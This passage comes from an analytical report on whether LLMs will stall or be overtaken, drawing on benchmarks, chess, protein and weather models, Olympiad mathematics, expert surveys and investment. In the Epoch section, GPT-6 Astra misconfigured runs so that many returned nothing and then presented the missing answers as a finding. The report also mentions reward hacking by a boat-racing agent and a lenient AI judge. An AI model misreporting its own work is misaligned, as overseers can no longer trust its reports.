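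| Diffusion and next-token (Ni and colleagues) | 1.7 billion parameters, 1.5 trillion tokens with repeats | 1.5 × 10²² |

Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its parameters for each token, so it would match the largest figure in the table after training on about 420 billion tokens. That is 7% of the number the 7-billion-parameter hybrid trained on.

Rankings can change even over a small range of model sizes. Merrill and colleagues also tested hybrids with Mamba-2 layers, measuring how well models predicted the answers to benchmark questions (lower scores are better). The Mamba-2 hybrid beat the transformer at 760 million parameters (0.732 versus 0.747) but lost to it at 1 billion (0.698 versus 0.682). Their preferred design stayed ahead throughout, but its lead shrank from 7% at 60 million parameters to 2% at 1 billion. Waleffe and colleagues' Mamba-2 hybrid beat a transformer at 8 billion parameters,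 so neither result should be read as a steady trend.

Equal conditions can also favour the established design, because engineers have spent years improving the tools for it, so a new design can lose without being worse. Prabhudesai and colleagues used training settings that others had tuned for next-token models, which may have understated diffusion's advantage. Merrill and colleagues found that their hybrid's scores dropped sharply unless they switched off some of the standard software's optimisations, which slowed the hybrid to between half and nine-tenths of the transformer's speed. Later changes to the software made up much of the difference.

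World models are even further from a fair test. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told the publication Transformer that today's general-purpose systems were roughly equivalent to GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters. They need far more data to improve as much as language models did between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and first-person video of everyday tasks is much harder to collect than text. Their current weaknesses and their promising demonstrations are therefore both poor evidence of what the approach could do.

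Matched experiments can reveal weaknesses that persist with more training, such as Mamba-2's difficulty looking up numbers in a phone book. They can't show whether a modest advantage at 7 billion parameters would remain in a model a hundred times larger that had gone through all the later stages of training. Finding out would require a company to train a very large model twice, once with each architecture, and it has little commercial reason to pay for the second one.

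## Where specialised systems and language models do the work

Companies often choose between an LLM, a specialised program and a person for a particular job, but they rarely compare architectures directly. Evidence from such jobs can show where LLMs fall short of the alternatives and how quickly those gaps are changing, though it can't isolate the effect of an architecture.

### Consultants using GPT-4

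The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from an experiment that Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran in 2023, when GPT-4 was new, with 758 consultants from the Boston Consulting Group. Each consultant first did a task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

About half the consultants worked on 18 tasks for an imaginary shoe company, such as proposing products for a neglected market and drafting marketing text. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better. Consultants who had scored below average on the baseline task gained the most.

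The other half advised a company on which of its brands to invest in. The spreadsheets alone were misleading, and the right answer depended on details in interview notes. About 84% of the consultants without AI answered correctly, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it. GPT-4 tended to produce a persuasive wrong answer, and many consultants accepted it.

The researchers designed the brand task to be outside GPT-4's abilities, so the result shows that such tasks existed but not how common they were. The study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, *Organization Science*, in March 2026 (Digital Data Design Institute, 2026). GPT-4 was three years old by then, so the study can't show where the frontier lies now, but it is good evidence that people can misjudge its location.

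### Freelance projects

The more recent *Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents working alone. It uses 240 completed projects, most of them from freelancers on the website Upwork. The projects include 3D models, floor plans, animation, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

An agent receives the client's brief and files, and three people compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which most of them think a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists the results, which run to July 2026:

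| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch, October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.8% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The Decoder gave 16.1% for Fable 5, an earlier figure based on 218 of the projects.

Some of the increase came from a better set-up. The original agents could spend up to $30 on each project. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the three newest models could spend $50, except Fable 5, which had $150 because its tokens cost more. They also had up to 24 hours, a computer with over 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised their work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is better evidence of a difference between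 models, since both had this set-up.

Agents still fail at many visual and spatial tasks. One task was to make a 3D model of an engagement ring with a new stone, and Fable 5's version had crude, rounded prongs. Another was to produce a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but its 3D model was malformed. Agents also failed at transcribing music and at playtesting a game in real time.

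These failures have little to do with how long a job takes a person. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates were flat or slightly higher for jobs that take people longer. METR's time horizon assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI, so it doesn't work as a summary of AI performance on this kind of job.

The results weaken the idea that LLMs must stall wherever a program can't check the answer. Mazeika and colleagues had to use human judges because even detailed scoring rubrics often missed what made a design unprofessional, yet the agents improved quickly. They may have improved most on projects made up of skills that developers can check, such as coding. A single overall rate can't show whether the agents have stopped improving at particular kinds of job.

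An attempt to automate the judging shows why training on such work is still difficult. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on four earlier agents. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9% and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, more than double the rates human judges gave them. It ranked the models well, but a developer who used its verdicts as rewards would probably reward some work that only looked finished. To catch the fake bathroom picture, a judge had to open the 3D file in the right program, and agents are bad at that sort of task.

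RLI also leaves out jobs that require talking to the client, working in a team, physical labour or waiting to see the effect of the work. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that high scores on RLI and two similar benchmarks would not mean that AI could automate whole professions, because the benchmark tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained.

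Epoch AI tested newer models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that staff would have to meet. Both did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing.

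### Chess

Chess offers the clearest comparison between LLMs and a specialised system. Players have Elo ratings, and a 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested LLMs against a chess engine and rated the strongest of them, OpenAI's o3, at about 758. LLMs have since become much better, and the leading Gemini models of 2026 rate around 2,100 to 2,250 on a scale matched to the website Lichess, although each has played only about 20 games at most.

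| Player | How it chooses a move | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| o3 at low effort | Reasons in text | About 758 |
| Leading Gemini models of 2026 | Reason in text | About 2,100 to 2,250 |
| Llama-type model trained on chess | Predicts the move directly | 2,630 |
| Stockfish 17.1 | Searches through positions | 3,653 |

The ratings come from different pools of opponents, so small gaps mean little. For example, one Google DeepMind chess transformer is rated 2,682 in one source and 2,895 in another. But the gap between Stockfish and the best LLMs is over 1,400 points, which would mean odds of more than 3,000 to 1 in Stockfish's favour if the ratings were on the same scale.

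Training data helps explain the gap. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) trained the Llama-type model on chess and estimated that it was stronger than about 90% of human grandmasters. Llama is a family of ordinary LLMs, so a transformer can play far better than today's general LLMs if it has enough chess in its training data. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) also improved an ordinary LLM, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, by fine-tuning it on chess, which brought it close to much larger reasoning models.

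Stockfish's other advantage is search. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* explains that engines like it evaluate millions of positions per second, while LLMs rely on pattern recognition to narrow the choice of moves. The Stockfish rating comes from a secondary compilation, *LLMs vs Traditional Chess Engines* (2026), but no one seriously disputes that engines are far ahead.

Even the chess transformers depend partly on search. Google DeepMind's model learned from positions that the Stockfish engine had evaluated, so the engine did the searching during training instead of during the game.

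Chess therefore supports only the claim that language models are one approach among many. A different design is still much stronger than LLMs and much cheaper per move. LLMs have not reached a plateau at chess, since their play improved greatly within about a year.

### Proteins, weather and tables

In several sciences, specialised systems have an advantage because they use data that LLMs rarely see, in a format suited to that data. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. The 2021 version, AlphaFold 2, starts by finding related proteins in other species. If two amino acids tend to change together during evolution, they are probably close to each other in the folded protein.

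AlphaFold 2 keeps a grid with an entry for every pair of amino acids and updates it repeatedly. Some of its layers process three amino acids at once, because the distances between three points have to be consistent. It was trained on well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. A general LLM may have been trained on many papers about those structures, but their text seldom gives the position of every atom.

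AlphaFold 2 uses attention, as LLMs do, so architecture alone doesn't separate specialised systems from language models. Meta's ESMFold is even more like an LLM, because it replaced the search for related proteins with a language model trained to fill in missing amino acids. It was much faster than AlphaFold 2 but generally less accurate, especially for proteins with few known relatives. Training methods developed for text can therefore work well on proteins, but someone still has to train a model on proteins.

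Weather forecasting requires far more output than an LLM can reasonably write. Google DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) divides the world into a grid of about 1.04 million points and predicts 227 values at each of them, including temperature, wind and humidity at different heights. Each six-hour step contains 236 million numbers, and a ten-day forecast has 40 steps. Even if an LLM wrote each number as a single token, one step would fill more than 7,000 answers of the maximum length Ettinger and colleagues allowed Olmo 3.

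GraphCast produces the whole forecast in under a minute. In its developers' tests, it was more accurate than the leading European physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. But it still depends on physics-based models for its data. It was trained on about four decades of reconstructed weather, which scientists produced by combining old observations with such a model, and it needs an estimate of the current weather made in a similar way.

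LLMs are more competitive at predicting values from tables, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. For years, gradient-boosted trees were usually the best general-purpose method. They add up many small sets of yes-or-no rules, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Trees easily handle columns with unrelated units, and the order of the columns doesn't matter. An LLM has to read the table as a sequence, which for 10,000 rows and 100 columns contains a million values.

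Researchers in Freiburg designed TabPFN, a transformer for tables, and trained it on millions of artificial ones. It uses the known answers in a new table to predict the missing ones without further training. In a 2025 paper, its developers found that on tables of up to 10,000 rows it could do better in about three seconds than a combination of conventional methods tuned for four hours. The transformer architecture can clearly work well on tables, but the best results came from using different training data and applying attention differently than language models do.

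General LLMs have an advantage when examples are scarce, because they can use the meaning of the column names. Given columns labelled "age" and "blood pressure", an LLM can make a sensible guess about heart disease without any example patients to learn from. TabLLM turned table rows into sentences and found that an LLM could beat tree-based models when it had only a handful of examples. With more examples, the tree-based models generally caught up.

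### Cars and robots

Physical tasks also require sensors and quick decisions. Waymo's driverless taxis combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Waymo also tests its software over billions of simulated miles, where it can repeat rare events such as a child running into the road. Waymo's researchers compared its first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas and estimated that its cars had 85% fewer crashes involving suspected serious injury.

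No general chatbot has driven the cars in a taxi service, so there is no matching figure for LLMs. The closest comparison is EMMA, a system Waymo's researchers made in 2024 by adapting Gemini to take camera images and write the car's future path as text. EMMA did well on public driving datasets, but it could handle only a few video frames at a time, did not use lidar or radar, and needed a great deal of computation.

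Waymo has since added a model derived from Gemini to its driving software, to interpret unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. A separate network combines the sensor readings and reacts quickly. An LLM's general knowledge helps with unusual scenes because engineers can't list everything that might appear on a road, but the car still has to measure exactly how far away things are.

Robotics has gone further in combining specialised systems with language models. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) started from a model trained on web text and images, then learned to output robot movements as tokens. It succeeded 62% of the time in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for an earlier system without the web training. RT-2 could apply familiar movements to new objects, but new movements had to come from recordings of robots, not from the web.

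Later systems often give movement its own component. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, adds a second network to a vision-language model to produce smooth movements at up to 50 steps per second. Robots can walk without using language at all. Researchers at ETH Zurich and NVIDIA trained thousands of simulated four-legged robots in parallel, and the robots learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes. The same controller then worked on a real robot.

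Driving and robotics are good evidence that models can't learn enough about movement from text alone. They are weaker evidence that specialised systems and language models will stay separate, since developers have begun to put LLMs inside driving and robotic systems and train them on data about movement.

### How general models caught up in Olympiad mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest case in which general LLMs caught up with specialised systems. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. People first translated the problems into formal language. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step.

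Because Lean checks proofs exactly, DeepMind could train AlphaProof much as it had trained its chess and Go programs. AlphaProof searched for proofs of a very large number of statements, and each proof that Lean accepted became training material. During the contest it also trained on variations of the problems. It solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, while human contestants have nine hours for all six.

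A year later, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think each scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 problems, enough for gold. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit. The Olympiad's graders marked Google's answers, and former medallists marked OpenAI's.

The 2024 and 2025 problems were different, so the scores of 28 and 35 aren't directly comparable. Specialised systems had improved too. Harmonic's Aristotle and ByteDance's Seed-Prover, which both write proofs in Lean, also solved five of the six problems in 2025, though Seed-Prover took longer than the contest allows. General LLMs had caught up with specialised systems but had not clearly overtaken them.

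LLMs caught up partly because RLVR had taught them to reason at length and go back over their work, and because developers used much more computation for each answer. Deep Think, for example, explores several lines of reasoning at once and combines them.

Developers also found ways to reward proofs written in ordinary language. OpenAI and Google published few details, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its method for DeepSeekMath-V2 in November 2025. It trained one model to score proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, using examples that experts had graded. DeepSeek also checked whether the errors this model reported were real. It then trained a second model to write proofs that scored well and to assess its own work accurately. This system also solved five of the six problems from 2025.

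DeepSeek's method replaced Lean's exact check with a learned judge, which worked better on proofs than the Center for AI Safety's judge did on freelance projects. One likely reason is that the text of a proof contains everything needed to judge it, while a judge of floor plans has to open several files and check details such as whether a staircase leads anywhere.

Calling Deep Think "general" also needs some qualification, because Google gave it extra training on theorem proving, a collection of good solutions and some advice on approaching Olympiad problems. AlphaProof, in turn, was not wholly separate from LLMs, since it started from a pretrained language model and used Gemini to translate problems for its training. The methods became more similar, which was easier in mathematics than it would be in weather forecasting because both the problem and the answer fit in a few pages of text.

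### LLMs that use or write specialised systems

Many working systems combine an LLM with specialised tools. In the original RLI tests, agents could call separate programs to generate images, speech and video. Some of their successes were logos and advertisements, so the image generator probably accounts for at least part of that success. In one failure, an agent produced a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The video generator usually made clips of that length, and the agent apparently didn't join enough of them together.

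A tool helps only if the LLM can use it well. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the RLI projects when it worked through typed commands, but 0.8% when it could also operate programs with a mouse and keyboard. The difference is two projects and may be chance, but there is no evidence here that access to more software was enough to improve the results.

Whether an LLM combined with a specialised system, such as a chess engine, counts as one approach or several depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. If an LLM sends a protein sequence to AlphaFold and explains the result, the whole product looks general, but AlphaFold still predicts the protein's shape.

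An LLM is harder to separate from its tool when it takes over the tool's method. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes research that combined a language model with search in two ways: an outside program searched through possible moves with the model's guidance, or the model itself wrote out a tree of possible moves as text. The research achieved grandmaster-level chess with a search closer in size to a human player's. Someone could remove and test the outside program, but the written tree is part of the model's own reasoning, so search is no longer a strength that only other designs have.

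An LLM can also write the specialised program itself, such as a chess engine that plays better than the LLM does. The engine and the LLM still have different strengths, but the user needed only the LLM to get both, and nobody had to build the engine in advance. In this case, the claim that language models are one approach among many would hold for the programs that perform the tasks, but not for the systems that people have to develop.

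How often this could happen depends on what the specialised system needs. An LLM can already have the rules, some computation and a good search algorithm, which are what a chess engine needs. A new AlphaFold would need measured protein structures, and a new GraphCast would need decades of weather records. An LLM could write the training program for either, but it couldn't supply the data from memory. To build a driving system, it would need a fleet of cars or a very good simulator. A general system can therefore absorb specialised systems that depend on search more easily than those that depend on measurements.

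If the data are public, as protein data and much weather data are, an LLM agent could still download them and train the specialised model. It would need a lot of computation and would have to get many engineering decisions right. This model would be separate from the LLM, with a different format and training objective, even though no person had designed it.

### Cost and history

Which systems people use today depends on price and past investment as well as ability. A game of chess against a leading Gemini model costs between about 15 cents and $4, while Stockfish is free and runs on a phone. At those prices, even an LLM that played as well as Stockfish would be a poor choice for analysing a million games.

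Caution can also keep an older approach in use after a better one exists, because the older one has a track record that the newcomer lacks. Waymo's safety figures apply to its present combination of sensors and software, so a company that replaced them with a single general model would have to show again that its cars were safe. The European weather centre began running its own machine-learning forecast in 2025 but kept running its physics-based one.

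Adoption can also change abruptly when quality passes a threshold. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their tests because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. A person still has to find and fix the mistakes in the tasks on which models met 65% of the requirements. A model could therefore improve at a job for years without anyone handing it over.

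Demand for AI-related work is an even less direct measure of AI's ability. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that freelance projects related to AI had larger budgets and took more hours. Clients may be paying people to do what AI can't, or starting larger projects because AI has made parts of them cheaper.

For freelance work, AI may not save money even if each attempt is cheap. If running Fable 5 cost $100 per RLI project and it succeeded on 15.8% of them, each success would cost about $630, almost exactly the average price of a project, not counting the cost of having someone check the work. A client could save a lot by using AI only on the projects where it would succeed, but AI's abilities are so uneven that it is hard to know in advance which those are.

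## Expert surveys, forecasts and investments

While buyers choose among existing systems, researchers and investors have to guess which systems will be better in ten years. They may know of unpublished results, but they may also be loyal to a method or have money at stake. The dates for some of their older predictions have passed, so we can check how accurate those predictions were.

### What AI researchers told the AAAI

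In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of the field that included a survey of its community, with 475 respondents (AAAI, 2025). About two-thirds worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and roughly a fifth were students. In the result that made the news, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI (quoted in O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*).

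Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76% had said this about scaling up large language models. But the question was about scaling up "current AI approaches", which include more than LLMs, and scaling up is only part of what developers do. Someone who expected LLMs to reach AGI after a few changes to their training could have answered "unlikely". Toner says that researchers at the companies spend much of their time looking for new things that improve with scale, and RLVR was one of them. The AAAI panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models had only just appeared, so respondents may not have counted RLVR as a current approach.

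The question doesn't measure how confident people were, either, since someone who gave scaling a 5% chance of reaching AGI and someone who gave it 40% could both have chosen "unlikely". It is also about AGI rather than plateaus, and LLMs could fall short of AGI for decades while still improving at every task.

Another question in the survey bears more directly on whether language models are one approach among many. Respondents estimated the minimum share of symbolic techniques an AI system would need for human-level reasoning. Symbolic techniques apply fixed rules to explicit statements, as a program for algebra or formal logic does. About 62% of those who answered put the share at half or more, and 25% put it at three-quarters or more.

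Such a percentage is hard to interpret. When an LLM writes and runs a program, the program follows explicit rules, but there is no agreed way to calculate how much of the combined system is symbolic. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% chose reasoning, and 79% of those said the topic was relevant to their own research, so specialists in it may be overrepresented. Only 31% answered the questions on embodied AI (AI that learns by acting through a physical body). Three-quarters of them agreed that embodiment was important for the future of AI research, but researchers can hold that view without predicting that LLMs will stall without bodies.

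O'Donovan and colleagues ran a much larger survey in June and July 2024, with 4,260 respondents who had published AI papers. They asked mainly about AI's benefits and risks. They criticise surveys that ask researchers for predictions, arguing that such surveys present researchers as having special knowledge of the future and hide their uncertainty and disagreement.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

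The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tries to capture that uncertainty by asking for probabilities. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who did very well in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

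The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these probabilities by 80% gives a rough overall forecast of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

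The definition covers every occupation, so one lasting weakness could delay AGI by decades. A panellist who named 2050 might expect slow progress everywhere, or fast progress in most jobs and very slow progress in a few. The definition also doesn't specify the kind of system, so an LLM, a world model or a combination of designs would all count.

In the same survey, the median expert expected AI to complete software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success by 2030. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. Experts therefore expect about 20 years to pass between AI completing day-long programming tasks and AI outperforming people in every office job. METR's software tasks are tidier than real jobs, which explains some of the gap, but the panel still seems to expect very uneven progress. These forecasts don't show that the panel expects any ability to stop improving.

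The panel has also made forecasts for single subjects. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered questions about science and medicine in August and September 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these famous mathematics problems carries a $1 million prize. AI could meet the "substantially help" condition even if mathematicians did most of the work.

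Of the 277 experts, 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, and 157 were economists or researchers at policy think tanks. This mix suits forecasts of AI's effects on society, but most of these experts have no special knowledge of whether a recurrent network will outperform a transformer. Murphy and colleagues also found that about half the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so the medians don't show how wide the range of views was.

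### Researchers who want a different approach

Some well-known researchers have left large AI companies to build alternatives. Their arguments differ, and not all of them expect LLMs to stall.

LeCun left Meta in 2025 and launched AMI Labs to work on world models. An article in Transformer quotes his view that scaling LLMs alone will not lead to human-level AI. He plans to build one system that would learn how the world works by watching and listening, and another that would act, observe the results and apply what it learned to new situations. The article uses driving to illustrate the gap he wants to close. Learners in Florida need 50 hours of supervised practice, while Waymo's software has driven more than 200 million miles.

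AMI Labs hopes that world models will eventually help with more than physical tasks. For example, a manager who wants to enter a new market has to break that goal into steps and predict the effects of each. Supporters of world models suspect that LLMs are unreliable on long jobs because they model cause and effect poorly. This explanation has become less convincing for software, where LLMs' time horizons grew from minutes to many hours without a separate world model. It may still apply to work in which an LLM can't run a test after each step.

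David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind until 2026, wants AI to learn from its own experience rather than from human writing. He studied under Sutton, who holds a similar view. Silver's main evidence is AlphaZero, a 2017 program that learned several board games by playing against itself and beat the leading specialised programs, including Stockfish. AlphaZero's knowledge of chess would not transfer to another field, but the same learning method might work there.

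The difficulty is that most work lacks the exact rules, unlimited free practice and obvious winner of a board game. In an early OpenAI experiment, reinforcement learning agents in a boat-racing game learned to collect points by driving in circles instead of finishing the race. A system trained only on rewards would be especially prone to such mistakes, since it would not have learned people's usual aims from their writing.

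When Silver announced his company, Ineffable Intelligence, he wrote that generative language, video and code would succeed without him. He seems to support the claim that language models are one approach among many, but not the claim that AI progress will level off in some tasks and not others.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, divides recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. Now that models are so large, he thinks the field is returning to research, "just with big computers". His account leaves open whether that research will produce a rival to LLMs or another stage of training for them, like RLVR.

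Yuan Cao, formerly of DeepMind, argues that LLMs can't produce truly new ideas. He compares an LLM to a net whose mesh gets finer with more data and parameters but still has holes. In his view, people keep changing their concepts and the links between them, while an LLM's parameters stay fixed after training. His company, Unreasonable Labs, combines LLMs with symbolic reasoning, which is called neurosymbolic AI. Fixed parameters are less limiting than he suggests, because an LLM can write a new definition into its context and reason with it, though it will lose the idea afterwards unless somebody saves it.

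Hassabis holds a middle position. In a podcast interview quoted by Transformer, he said that existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation", and he gave roughly even odds that one or two big ideas were still missing. This view is more favourable to current methods than his remark at Davos that today's LLMs were not a path to human-level intelligence. The two statements are compatible if "some innovation" means a lot of work.

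### Expectations at Anthropic and OpenAI

Leaders of the two companies expect much faster progress than the forecasting panel does. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said that AGI could arrive as early as 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that systems pointing towards it were "coming into view". According to *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection by the blogger jessicata, Altman also expected models to improve as quickly in the second half of the decade as in the first, and OpenAI expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028.

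Toner sets out the reasons for expecting the present approach to go on working:

- Progress over the past 10 to 15 years came from many small and medium-sized improvements. She counts even the transformer as one of these, since it was a big improvement on earlier networks for text but not a complete change of direction. Developers may not need a breakthrough.
- Besides reasoning training, learning from images and sound and training agents at scale were also at an early stage in May 2025.
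- Products bring in data. The more people use LLMs for real work, the more examples developers have for training the next ones.

She also lists long-standing problems with LLMs. They make things up, are overconfident and may do something impressive once without doing it reliably. They also don't learn gradually on the job, the weakness that Mollick stressed. Several of these problems affect nearly every kind of work, so if they persisted, they would hold LLMs back broadly rather than only in a few subjects.

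The companies' most ambitious hope is that AI will do the research that improves AI. Toner gives early evidence from 2025. AlphaEvolve sped up the training of a Gemini model by about 1%. In an informal survey by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, junior machine learning staff estimated that AI made them 10% to 150% more productive, and senior staff estimated 2% to 30%, though people can easily misjudge how much time a tool saves them. METR's later estimate for Anthropic suggests a much larger effect but is very uncertain.

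Toner thinks that errors, poor judgement about what to study and the need for real-world trials could all slow this down. According to Transformer, LLMs are increasingly likely to reach some threshold of general intelligence before another approach overtakes them. It adds that some people expect a new approach to be necessary but doubt that humans will have to find it. In that case, LLMs might become good enough to design the approach that overtakes them.

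Large companies are investing in other approaches besides LLMs. OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the original transformer paper, to study new architectures. Google DeepMind and Microsoft are building world models, and Meta hired the researcher who had led DeepMind's work on them. A company may do this even if it thinks LLMs are most likely to succeed, because missing a better design would be so damaging.

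### What investors have paid for

Start-ups working on alternatives have raised large sums. Transformer gives these figures for 2026:

| Company | Approach | Money raised | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | World models that predict abstract states | Over $1 billion | No plans for revenue. V-JEPA 2, an earlier model of this type from Meta, controlled a robot on short tasks |
| World Labs | World models that generate interactive scenes | $1 billion | Realistic scenes that may not form a consistent space |
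| Ineffable Intelligence | Reinforcement learning without human data | Over $1 billion | No product. AlphaZero came from Silver's earlier work |
| Odyssey | General-purpose world models | $310 million | Systems that its chief executive compares to GPT-2 |
| Unreasonable Labs | LLMs combined with symbolic reasoning | $13.5 million | Designs for materials and experiments |

The specific result that Unreasonable Labs cites does little to set its approach apart from LLMs. The company says its system designed a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, using layered scales like those on a butterfly's wing. Transformer's writer and her editor, neither of them an engineer, each gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, which produced a similar design that looked passable to them. Scientists have published on such structures for decades, so the idea was probably in the LLM's training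 data.

Together these five companies have raised at least $3.3 billion. Live Science puts venture capital for generative AI at $56 billion in 2024 alone, about 17 times as much, though that figure includes image and video generators as well as LLMs. Fortune put spending on computing hardware and energy at hundreds of billions of dollars in early 2025.

The comparison doesn't mean the odds are 17 to 1 in favour of LLMs, because much of the money for LLMs pays for running products that people already use, while the newer companies mostly need money for research. Investors can also back an alternative without thinking it will probably win. World Labs reportedly raised its $1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, which would give the investors about a fifth of the company. If success would make World Labs worth $500 billion, that fifth would be worth $100 billion, and the investors would break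 even with a 1% chance of success (ignoring the wait and any new shares the company sells later). World Labs could also do well by selling scenes for games or robot training, without competing with LLMs.

Companies can also attract investment by adopting a label. Alexandre LeBrun, the chief executive of AMI Labs, predicted in March that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to attract funding. Nearly everyone quoted on either side has a financial stake in being right, and O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism about such people's assessments of a technology. The sums invested are better evidence that serious researchers now have the money to test other approaches than evidence that those approaches will work.

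### How past predictions turned out

The best-known prediction of a stall is *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. The essay argues that scaling might already be running into limits, because larger models had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Marcus also argued that getting better at predicting words was not the same as understanding. In one of his tests, he gave GPT-3 a story about someone adding a little grape juice to cranberry juice, and GPT-3 wrote that the drinker was dead.

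This was a poor forecast about reasoning. ChatGPT appeared later that year, and LLMs went on to reach gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. However, Marcus had hedged with "may" and "perhaps", and he was right that truthfulness would be a lasting problem. Three years later, Toner still listed invented facts among the main unsolved issues.

His remedy was to combine neural networks with symbolic methods. He pointed to a 2021 contest at NetHack, a dungeon game with a new map each time, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entry by about three to one. Later events partly support him. AlphaProof combined a neural network with a formal proof checker, and LLM agents now write and run ordinary programs. But general LLMs then achieved similar results to AlphaProof's while writing proofs in plain language, so symbolic checking helped in mathematics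 but wasn't essential.

Forecasters who gave probabilities also underestimated progress in mathematics. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The superforecasters put the chance of a gold-level result at the Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts in the subject put it at 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). One miss like this does not show that either group forecasts poorly.

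The panel's 2026 forecast for software looks too low as well. Experts gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for METR's 80% time horizon by the end of the year, and superforecasters gave 3.5 hours. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

In 2023 jessicata set a puzzle that asks for a sequence of 20 words with a particular pattern of repetitions. She thought that LLMs might solve that exact puzzle but would probably still fail at something similar that people find easy. She later marked this prediction as wrong because she had underestimated reasoning models.

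People have also overestimated progress. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Marcus replied in 2022 that not one radiologist had lost their job to it. A program could read scans better than a radiologist and still not do the rest of the job, so Marcus's point doesn't quite test Hinton's claim. But Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists depended on AI doing the whole job, and he was wrong about that.

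In 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. After six months, jessicata judged the prediction false, though readers disagreed about whether he meant lines of code or useful work. He was not far off for one product. According to Toner, the lead engineer of Anthropic's Claude Code said Claude had written about 80% of its code. Another commentator said that Manus, an AI agent, needed only six more months of improvement to replace half of all white-collar jobs. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects on the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025.

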